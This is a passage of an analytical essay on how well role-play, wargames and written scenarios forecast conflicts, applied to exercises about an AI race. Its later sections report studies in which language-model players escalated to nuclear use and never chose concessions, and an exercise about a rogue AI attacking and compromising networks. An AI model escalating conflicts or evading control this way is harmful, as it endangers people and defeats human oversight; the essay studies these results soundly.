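The averages cover 354 forecasts by unaided students, 101 by game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and managers, how accurate each method would be. The median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

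Green reports that role-play reduced error by 47% compared with game theorists' forecasts. This figure is the average of the relative reductions in each conflict, which ranged from 24% to 68%. In the football dispute, for example, game theorists were wrong 71% of the time and role-players 40% of the time, a reduction of 44% (31 ÷ 71). Across all the conflicts, game theorists were wrong 69% of the time on average and role-players 38%, a gap of 31 percentage points and a relative reduction of 45%.

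The table omits one of the original six conflicts, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The consumers on the other side were not represented. Game theorists' forecasts for this case were 84% correct, against 76% for role-play. Armstrong argued for leaving it out because the opposing parties never interacted, and Green agreed. They made this choice after seeing the results, which is usually a reason for suspicion, but including the case would make little difference. It would raise the game theorists' average from 31% to 37% and the role-players' from 62% to 63%.

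Role-play was even more accurate when Green used the most common decision among the groups, which was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common prediction. The exception was the artists' protest, where most groups chose something similar to the real decision. A single group was wrong more than a third of the time, so anyone using this method would need several groups.

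Green found no sign that the game theorists in his experiments had built formal models of the conflicts, and he accepts that he may have tested only their judgement. His results therefore don't show that game theory itself forecasts badly, nor do they refute RAND's models of the AI race, which RAND used more to explain incentives than to predict a decision.

### Why the parties need to meet

People often advise negotiators to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Green and Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011) by asking people to think through how each party would see a conflict before predicting the decision. Across nine conflicts, students were right 33% of the time and postgraduates at a naval college, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students took on the roles and interacted, they were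 right 60% of the time.

A likely explanation is that one person can't keep track of how each party's response changes what the others do next. A union negotiator may intend to compromise and then take offence at the first offer. In a role-play, one person makes that offer and another has to react to it.

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, every player is an American official. When the players discuss what Beijing would do, they are only thinking about a role, and in Green and Armstrong's tests that was barely more accurate than guessing. Intelligence Rising has teams for both governments, so it is closer to the method that worked in Green's experiments, although those experiments had no equivalent of its dice, technology tree or facilitator's rulings.

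Comparing a conflict with past cases can also improve forecasts. In structured analogies, experts list similar conflicts, rate how similar they are and say how each one ended. An administrator then uses a fixed rule to turn their answers into a forecast. In tests on eight conflicts, Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, found that these forecasts were right 46% of the time, against 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time, about as accurate as the role-playing students. But nobody has direct experience of an AGI race, and people who compare it to the nuclear arms race disagree about how similar the two are.

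Even an accurate role-play helps only if someone believes it. In 1999 executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand power company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a newly divided electricity market. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they thought their competitors would and should do. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". Like Shell's use of scenarios, this is one company's success story, but it illustrates a problem for any method whose main benefit is surprising people.

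### Armstrong's defence, and the missing replication

Reviewers of Green's first paper objected to several features of the design, and Armstrong (2002) answered each one in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. One objection was that 21 game theorists were too few. Armstrong replied that they were predicting other people's behaviour, not their own, and that surveys of expert opinion usually need only 5 to 20 experts.

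The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. Armstrong left out each conflict in turn to check whether any one of them was responsible for the result, and role-play's error was still 42% to 54% lower than the game theorists'. He also considered whether researchers had picked conflicts with surprising endings, which would make ordinary judgement look bad. If they had, role-play's advantage should have been larger in the conflicts that were hard to judge, but it was about the same in the easy ones. These checks are reassuring about the conflicts studied, but they can't show that those conflicts are typical.

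Armstrong thought the remaining biases favoured game theory. The game theorists had volunteered, had as much time as they wanted and knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students who happened to be in class. Participants might also have sensed what the researchers hoped to find and tried to give it to them. To do so, the role-players would have had to guess which decision was the real one, and Armstrong cited evidence that people in experiments care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter.

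Armstrong was too involved in Green's work to referee it neutrally. He had designed the earlier studies, supplied much of the data and, with the editor's permission, told Green that the journal would accept his paper if he responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong was open about all this, and he asked someone who believed in game theory to repeat or extend the study, which is what it most needed.

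Green partly replicated the result with three more conflicts. Role-play was right 63% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for the original five. The game theorists improved from 26% to 39%, so the commentators may have had a point about the choice of conflicts. But Green again wrote the descriptions and ran the sessions, so this was not an independent test. In 2005 he could find no research other than his own and Armstrong's that compared reasonable methods of forecasting decisions in conflicts.

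### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Only the Euphrates dispute was a confrontation between governments. Nine of the ten role-playing groups got it right, but so did six of the eight game theorists. If two of the role-playing groups had chosen differently, the gap would have almost disappeared. The strongest evidence for role-play comes from disputes over pay, sales and investment, where both sides have a fairly clear idea of what they can offer and what happens if talks fail.

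Green's forecasters also chose from a list that contained the right answer, or something close to it. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the conflict had ended. A designer who wanted to forecast the next move in an AI race would have to think of the options in advance. If the list had a 50% chance of including the true outcome, and role-players picked it 62% of the time when it was there, their overall accuracy would be 31%.

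The real parties were also about to make one particular decision. The nurses and their managers were going to meet and would either agree or not. A race to AGI involves a long series of decisions by governments, companies and perhaps the AI systems themselves, and some of these actors may not exist yet. Even if players had a 62% chance of predicting each decision correctly, they would have only a 24% chance of predicting the first three correctly (0.62³), and after an early mistake they would be acting out a different conflict.

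Players also rely on the description for information about the technology. Students know roughly what a strike is and what it costs, but they can't learn by negotiating whether an AI system will be able to break into a rival's networks, or whether a stolen model will be useful without more chips. If the description is wrong, a group might behave just as real officials would in that situation and still give a bad forecast.

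There is even less evidence about forecasts that look many years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past long-range exercises, partly because so many of the forecasts were too vague to score. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored political experts for decades, and his colleagues did manage to score some long-range forecasts, using questions that Tetlock had put to experts in 1988 and 1997. They chose national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, which change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters what *Long range subjective probability* calls a "sporting chance". AI has been changing quickly, so it is much harder to forecast.

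Role-play would not necessarily do worse than other methods on an AI race. Expert judgement and game theory face the same difficulties, and they did no better than guessing on easier problems. But the 62% figure applies to narrower questions, such as whether China's negotiators would accept a particular inspection proposal at a meeting next month. Designers could write down the options for such a question, run several groups on it and publish the results before the meeting. After a few dozen cases, they would know much more than anyone does now about how well role-play predicts US-China decisions.

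### What military wargames got right and wrong

Armed forces have played wargames for two centuries, but few people have compared the games with later events. John Curry, who runs the History of Wargaming Project, has collected and replayed declassified games. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) concludes that such games are often wrong about future wars but still useful.

Curry found that the US Naval War College's 1936 wargame rules and scenarios differed from the actual war with Japan. The designers expected one decisive battle between big ships, mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role and no convoys. The real war had many smaller battles dominated by air power, and much of the gunnery took place at night. The designers also knew nothing about Japan's new torpedo, which could travel 20 kilometres. The college's games between the world wars still have an excellent reputation.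 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet, said in 1950 that officers had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

Curry and Nimitz may both be right, because they were judging different things. Curry acknowledges that rules alone don't show what players learned, and designers sometimes deliberately choose unlikely situations. Officers who had spent years practising against Japan could have become better at handling surprises even if the games got the aircraft wrong. Nimitz was speaking at the college that had run the games, five years after winning the war.

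Cold War games about tank battles gave such different odds for the same encounter that most of them must have been wrong. Curry compared the chance that a Soviet T-62 tank would hit and destroy a stationary British Chieftain 750 metres away. It was 96% for a single shot in a British game, 6% for a 30-second turn in an American game of about the same date, and 50% and 69% in two others. Players who used the British rules would have learned never to let a Soviet tank get that close, while those who used the 6% rules might have thought it safe to stay and fight.

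A shared omission can be more dangerous, because comparing games won't reveal it. Curry calculates that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe before the mid-1970s would have run out of supplies in about three days if NATO had held on. He puts a Soviet tank division's supply vehicles at about 250 in that period, compared with 1,500 by 1980. None of the games he could examine included this weakness, although most games of this type are still classified or lost. His calculation is also untested, because the war never happened. AI exercises may have similar gaps. If every designer assumes that a government can quickly find enough electricity for a crash programme, agreement between their games is not evidence that it could.

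How accurate a wargame looks can depend heavily on when it is judged, as a game about Ukraine shows. The commercial board game, from 2003, had Russia deploying perhaps 150,000 troops and NATO immediately sending as many. Curry compared it with the fighting that began in 2014 and thought its assumptions about scale were completely wrong. Two years after he published, Russia invaded with well over 100,000 troops. The game had been badly wrong about 2014 and about NATO, which still didn't send an army, but not about the size of the force Russia might eventually use.

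The clearest success in Curry's review was a series of wargames that had constant feedback from a real war. From 1942, Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff in Britain re-enacted recent German submarine attacks on Atlantic convoys, using reports from the escort ships. They worked out where the submarines must have been, devised a better response and taught it to ship captains. They then used the captains' experience at sea in the next games. If a tactic failed, Roberts could find out within weeks. People who run AGI games have no such feedback, although they could check individual rules, such as the odds of stealing data from a well-defended company, against real incidents.

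### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also prevent a game from producing an answer they don't want. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a US$250 million exercise to try out new ideas about fast, networked warfare. It combined computer simulation with live forces and involved about 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf region. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked first with a barrage of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, the Americans lost 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

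The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by making him expose his air defences and forbidding him to shoot at aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command in protest, and the American side won. Officials said the exercise had validated their main concepts, but the command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions on the enemy had in effect scripted the ending.

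Refloating the ships made sense because thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse and would have learned little if the exercise had ended in its first days. Van Riper's victory wasn't a reliable forecast either, since defenders of the exercise argue that the simulation placed the fleet unrealistically close to the shore and didn't represent its defences properly. The mistake was to restrict the enemy and then present the result as a test of the plan.

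An AI exercise could go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. For example, a China team might sabotage the leading American laboratory in the first half-hour, and the facilitator might reverse the move so that the players can go on to discuss superintelligence. That discussion may be well worth having, but a report that left out the sabotage would make the American lead look safer than it was in the game.

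### Why a detailed story seems likely

Written scenarios have a different problem, which is that people often judge a story more probable when it has more detail. Adding a detail can't make a story more probable, because A and B can't both happen unless A happens. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their most famous example, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

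Critics think this experiment exaggerates the error. Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and fewer make the mistake when the question asks how many of 100 such women fit each description. These objections apply less well to another experiment, in which each person saw only one version of the question. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%).

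The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Scenarios about AI contain many such reasons. A reader may doubt that Washington will take control of an AI company in 2027, but find it believable after reading that China stole a model, a whistleblower went to the press and the president's advisers panicked. These details make the takeover seem more likely, but the full story is less likely than a takeover alone because it requires three more things to happen.

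The probability of a whole story falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten will happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). A reader could find each step likely and still be almost 90% sure that the story as a whole was wrong.

### What scenario exercises did to experts

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that imagining several futures makes people less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock tried this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which the economics website Econlib (2006) summarises. The experts worked through ways Canada might break up or hold together, and different futures for Japan's economy.

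Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts found each outcome more believable as they filled in the details, but they didn't lower their probabilities for the others. They also gave higher probabilities to outcomes that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

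The experts most affected were those who knew the subject well and were open to many views, and whose forecasts were usually better than average. People committed to one big theory dismissed the strange futures and avoided the error. This is a concern for AI scenario projects, which tend to recruit well-informed people who are willing to take unusual possibilities seriously.

Adding up someone's probabilities can catch part of the problem. If they total 158%, dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, so a future rated at 40% becomes about 25%. Rescaling doesn't help if the exercise raised the probabilities of the wrong futures more than those of the right ones. It also requires people to write down numbers, and several of the AI scenario sets give none. A reader could finish all five of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios finding each more plausible than before, without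 asking which other futures must have become less likely.

Training can make scenario thinking less harmful, and perhaps useful. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training, or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and to use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%, a mistake the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had made.

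Scenario training and probability training both improved forecasts over the first year, but probability training helped significantly more, and the researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible), so someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. Among people working alone, forecasts made in the first week a question was open averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Midway through the time a question was open, the averages were 0.40 without training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training.

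Those results are for a short lesson and for questions that stayed open for about three months on average. Nobody in the tournament spent a year writing a story, as the *AI 2027* team did. That story's record on technology has been fairly good so far, but no comparison group of equally informed people made the same forecasts without writing one, so the team might have done as well with a spreadsheet. There is also little research on the other uses of scenarios. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Mayer, Fischbach and colleagues, 2017) noted that few studies had measured how either scenarios or forecasts help people make decisions.

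### What an improbable story is good for

Scenario writers can reasonably reply to the ten-step calculation that the steps in a story are rarely independent, because one underlying cause can produce several of them. If AI learns to automate programming sooner than most people expect, it will probably automate research sooner too, and governments will probably notice sooner.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will progress quickly, in which case each of the ten steps has a 99% chance of happening. Otherwise, each has only a 61% chance. Someone who doesn't know which case is true should still give each step an 80% chance. But the chance of all ten happening is about 46% (0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.61¹⁰), more than four times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the case where AI progresses quickly.

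Correlation between steps can only raise a story's probability so far, though. A story can't be more likely than its least likely step, so ten steps at 80% each give at most 80%, however closely they are linked. Some steps also make others less likely. A government that discovers the theft of one AI model will probably guard the next one better, so a story with two thefts may be less likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Events with a common cause may also happen at different times. Fast progress might make both automated research and a government takeover likely without making them likely to happen in the same year.

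The most likely story can also be improbable. Ten yes-or-no steps make 1,024 possible stories. If the steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the story in which they all happen has a probability of about 11%, and no other has more than about 3%. Someone describing a single future in detail should choose the most likely story and say that it will probably be wrong somewhere.

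Readers can compare real progress with such a story, as the AI Futures Project does when it measures progress as a percentage of the pace in *AI 2027*. A dated story also avoids the vagueness that Muehlhauser found in older long-range forecasts. Its claims have to be clear enough to check separately, but the story as a whole doesn't have to be likely. If the predicted coding benchmark score is reached late and the predicted revenue arrives on time, a forecaster has learned something about each, even though the story can no longer come true as written.

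## Would another group of players get the same result?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their conclusions from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, all run by three people. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. All three had helped design the game, and they decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover. They also wrote the paper, with a fourth author. They disclose all this, and add that they pushed the games' stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly".

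The patterns in these games could come from the nature of an AI race, from the three facilitators, or from the kind of people who played. The researchers would like other teams to design and run similar games so that the results can be compared.

### The people who ran the games

The facilitators sometimes ruled differently, for example on how to handle a government's attempt to nationalise a company and on how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe. The safety ruling can determine whether everyone loses. The facilitators also shared lessons between games, which made the games more consistent but means that their conclusions aren't independent. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

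The three facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Otherwise they relied on memory, in some cases of games from almost four years earlier. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and had all three write their answers separately before discussing them. Writing separately is good practice because it stops the first person to speak from steering the others, but it can't recover what nobody recorded. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how military games fail, includes one contributor's estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless someone collects it immediately.

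The facilitators found that Chinese teams were more consistent than American ones, but the game's rules may partly explain the difference. The American government team faced an election every two turns, or four years of game time, and a dice roll helped decide the winner. A Chinese team that faced a leadership struggle on the same schedule might have looked just as erratic. The players' acting may also have contributed, since even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

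### The people who played

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 in continental Europe, 1 in Singapore and 8 entirely online. Most groups heard about the game by word of mouth. Five games were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance, or were training to.

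The players' knowledge probably made the games more realistic, but the players may also have had similar opinions. In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the players' own views. A group of generals or venture capitalists might not have championed AI safety.

Players were much more comfortable acting as Western governments and companies than as Chinese ones. The facilitators say it isn't clear whether confident players were more accurate. This weakens their finding that Chinese teams took AI safety at least as seriously as American teams did. A British student who worries about AI may have China spend money on safety because that is what the student would do.

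Weuve and colleagues call this error "mirror imaging", and warn against the opposite error of having an enemy follow its official doctrine rigidly. They recommend special preparation for anyone who plays the other side. They also wouldn't cast a junior naval officer as president, because people tend to make the kind of decisions they make in their own jobs. Inexperience doesn't always ruin a role-play, since most of Green's successful role-players were students. But from a written description, a student can learn more about a nurses' strike than about how China's leaders would make a decision.

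Designers could test how much the choice of players matters by giving the same opening scenario to several teams of China specialists and several teams of the usual players, then comparing their first moves. If the two groups chose differently, the usual players' version of China would need correcting. Similar moves would mean the result didn't depend on which group played, though both groups might still be wrong about Beijing.

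### What a few runs can show

No team in these games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. A real government or company might act differently.

When an outcome never occurs in a set of runs, the standard approach is to calculate how likely it could be in each run and still have a 5% chance of never occurring. If the outcome has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With six runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 39%, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The table applies the same formula to different numbers of runs.

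| Independent runs | Exercise with that many runs | An outcome that never appeared could still occur up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most large military wargames | 95% of the time |
| 4 | Robot Insurgency | 53% |
| 6 | Two Moonshots | 39% |
| 10 | Viral Uplift | 26% |
| 26 | RAND's games on economic disruption | 11% |
| 43 | Intelligence Rising | 7% |
| 300 | A large series | 1% |

Nearly two in five groups might recommend a policy that none of the six groups in Two Moonshots recommended. Similarly, something that happened in all six runs might happen only 61% of the time. If it happened in three of the six, the usual 95% range for its true frequency runs from 12% to 88%.

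The 7% limit for Intelligence Rising is too low because it treats the 43 games as independent. If a team's decision to delay depended entirely on how the facilitator described the danger, and each facilitator described it the same way in every game, the 43 games would amount to three observations, one per facilitator, and the limit would be 63%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations in a clustered sample by dividing its size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. With about 14 games per facilitator and a correlation of 0.2, the 43 games count as about 12 independent games, and the limit rises from 7% to about 22%. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.2 is only an illustration. Players with similar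 backgrounds increase the uncertainty in the same way, even if they have never met.

More games of the same kind would not correct for differences between the players and real leaders. If 2% of people like these players would delay deployment, but 30% of real leaders would, a thousand more games would only give a more precise estimate of the 2%. The players also had a reason to deploy that no government has, because they had given up an afternoon to see how the race would end.

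### How wargames fail

Some faults would affect every group of players. Weuve and colleagues, who worked at the US Naval War College and the research organisation CNA, define an unhealthy game as one that doesn't meet its objectives. They list 21 reasons for this in five categories. The table gives one reason from each category, with an invented example from a game about AI.

| Kind of failure | One reason | Example |
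|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The event isn't really a game | Experts discuss a race, but nobody has to decide anything |
| Politics | Someone has settled the outcome in advance | The sponsor needs the game to favour a faster programme |
| Design | Players don't understand the technology | Nobody realises that a stolen model needs chips to run |
| Assessment | The facilitator waves something through and doesn't record it | A team rebuilds a data centre in one turn to keep the game moving |
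| Analysis | The report announces that the game "validated" an idea | One treaty holds in one game, so the report says that treaties work |

A new group of players might expose the design failure if one of them knew about chips, but they probably wouldn't reveal the sponsor's influence, because the same sponsor would still be paying. Two groups can therefore reach the same result because the sponsor wanted it.

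### A wargame as an experiment

In an experimental wargame, the designer runs many groups through the same crisis, varies one or two conditions, and randomly assigns each group to a version. Some groups will be more hawkish than others, but random assignment makes them equally likely to get any version. With enough groups, a clear difference in results between versions probably comes from what the designer changed.

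In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a game of this kind with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players acted as American officials advising the president during a fictional 2026 crisis, in which many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

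In the first move, each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams read randomly assigned briefings that described the weapon as accurate or inaccurate, and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo was also randomly assigned. Across the two moves, teams chose from 21 possible actions, including diplomacy, cyberattacks and an invasion.

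Only China's posture had a detectable effect on what the teams chose. It is surprising that the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect in a game about whether to trust an AI weapon, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of either. Although 214 people took part, they made only 48 sets of team decisions. If the teams were evenly divided, each comparison was between 24 teams and 24 others. When about half the teams choose an action, the margin of error on such a comparison is about 28 percentage points.

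This control meant that a team's recommendations in the first move had no effect on the second, so no team faced the consequences of a mistake. Rautenbach argues in *Play to prevent* that wargames produce more realistic data than surveys because players' decisions have consequences over several turns. A game with a fixed second move loses part of that advantage. Random assignment also doesn't make the players more representative, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective.

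Weuve and colleagues doubt that analysts should treat wargames as scientific evidence at all. They think a good analyst works more like a historian, asking why the players made their decisions and how those decisions led to later events. This advice is sensible for a large, one-time game with dozens of players and a team of umpires. It applies less to an experiment on one narrow question, where the designers planned the comparison before anyone played. A historian's questions would still help explain the result, for instance by showing whether the teams had discussed the weapon's accuracy and dismissed it, or had never noticed it in their briefing.

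### Can AI players supply thousands of runs?

Bringing hundreds of experts together is hard, but language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes one platform for this. If AI players behaved as people do, they could solve the problem of small samples.

Earlier attempts to replace human players with computer models were discouraging. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried it, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024), all five language models tested showed some form of escalation.

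Lamparth and colleagues also gave their Taiwan Strait crisis to three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams of six. They ran 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models are now several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but they show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate people better.

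The three models also differed from one another. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not. Longer simulated discussions also led to more aggressive choices.

Unlike real players, the simulated ones made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Whether the instructions described everyone on the team as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" also made no significant difference. In Hogan and Brennen's automated game, by contrast, the leaders' written personalities had a large effect, perhaps because the hawks' instructions specified what to do, while "sociopath" only describes a type of person. A designer who wants to simulate a cabinet of hawks can't assume that calling the players hawks will make them act that way.

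### Where does the escalation come from?

Newer models have played much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times, in a range of crises, and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced their intended action and then chose their actual one, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

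Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The models made about 650 choices, so if the choices were independent, the true rate of concessions would almost certainly be below 0.5%. But all the choices came from three models playing under one set of rules. A fourth model, or the same three under different rules, might have made concessions regularly.

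GPT-5.2 behaved differently when there was a deadline. Without one, it lost every game against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. With one, it won 75% of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. These percentages come from only six appearances without a deadline and eight with one, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The deadlines were also part of particular crises, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the effects of other details in those crises.

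The game's rules produced some of the most alarming results. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the game had replaced a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected similar results when they had AI players act out a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear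 weapons.

There are now three explanations for the escalation. According to League and Dawson, Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame the text that companies use to train models, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the goals designers give the players. They ran three versions of one game only a few times each, and they say this evidence can't settle the question. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so the list might explain the different results.

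They propose a proper experiment, with a few hundred runs of one scenario on one model. The runs would vary whether players set their own goals or are given them, and whether they choose moves from a list or move freely. With 300 runs, each comparison would be between 150 games and 150 others, and the margin of error would be about 11 points, compared with 28 in the human experiment. The model would have to stay the same throughout. Companies update their models, so a researcher who repeats the study a year later using a product with the same name may be testing a different model.

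A game with human opponents gives some evidence that instructions matter. In *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, banned some oil exports and staged misleading video, but never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it too measured and rational. Wolfe thinks this was partly because its instructions penalised escalation.

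AI players can use nuclear weapons in most games under one set of instructions and never mention them under another. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, because Wolfe used an older model than Payne and ran only one game. But a sponsor who saw only one of these results might confidently draw the wrong conclusion about how AI, or Russia, behaves in a crisis.

### Repeatable and still wrong

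League and Dawson compare running one model many times to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. A hundred weighings will give a very precise weight that is still too high. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran with AI players, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game, probably because the model was repeating real history. An AI player in a race to AGI might repeat the Cold War in the same way, and every run would then end in an arms race.

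Human players can sometimes notice when a game's model skews the results. In an essay included in *Wargame Pathologies*, Rubel recalls a large game between students of different war colleges, in which the staff used a RAND computer simulation to decide the outcome of each move. The players commanding the air force kept complaining about the results. The staff eventually discovered that the program rated their aircraft as only 25% effective at night, an assumption that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. The program had made the same mistake in every game, but noticing it took players who knew something about flying. AI players without that knowledge might have learned to attack by day instead.

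The risk grows if a language model also acts as the referee. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that what the model writes then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the model wrongly predicts that a cyberattack would disable a data centre for a year, the player will order the attack and the referee will let it succeed.

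League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with mathematical solutions, historical cases and human players. They accept that none of these fully solves the problem, especially for nuclear war, since there is no record of leaders fighting one against each other. Human players are an imperfect standard. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror people's decisions in a wargame wouldn't capture how weird people are. And even if GPT-4o had matched the experts on all 21 actions, it would have resembled 48 teams of people playing a game, and nobody has been able to compare those teams' choices with a real crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

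## Which decisions can an exercise support?

An official can use a two-hour exercise to find out whether the government has any way of tracing a cyberattack by AI agents, because the players will soon notice if it has none. The same exercise is far less help in deciding whether to spend billions of dollars trying to reach AGI before China. For that decision, the official needs to know how likely the winner is to stay ahead, which no player can discover.

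| Decision | What the official needs | What an exercise can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which missing capabilities to build | A list of gaps, with costs and priorities | Much of the list, but not the costs |
| How to handle a crisis | Practice | Practice for the people who attend |
| Whether to adopt a plan or treaty | Knowledge of where it could fail | Some weak steps, but no proof that the rest will work |
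| When to be ready | A date or a probability | Opinions, unless someone adds a forecast |
| Whether to race or seek an agreement | How long a lead would last and how the rival would respond | Arguments, and the players' beliefs |

### Finding out what is missing

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on who was behind the attack, so they wanted to be able to find out quickly. Smith and colleagues report that the players wished they had people who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, a way to trace an AI agent to its owner, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The players weren't sure the government could do this alone, since most AI experts work for private companies.

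They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might be imports, so the government would need help from foreign manufacturers. One group realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communication networks needed to organise a response. All four groups thought a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help.

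Officials can check findings like these after the exercise. They can ask which department has the authority to make a company disable its robots, and whether it has ever tried. If nobody knows, the gap is real, even if the attack is unlikely. Four runs are too few to estimate how often groups would choose a policy, but one run can be enough to reveal a gap.

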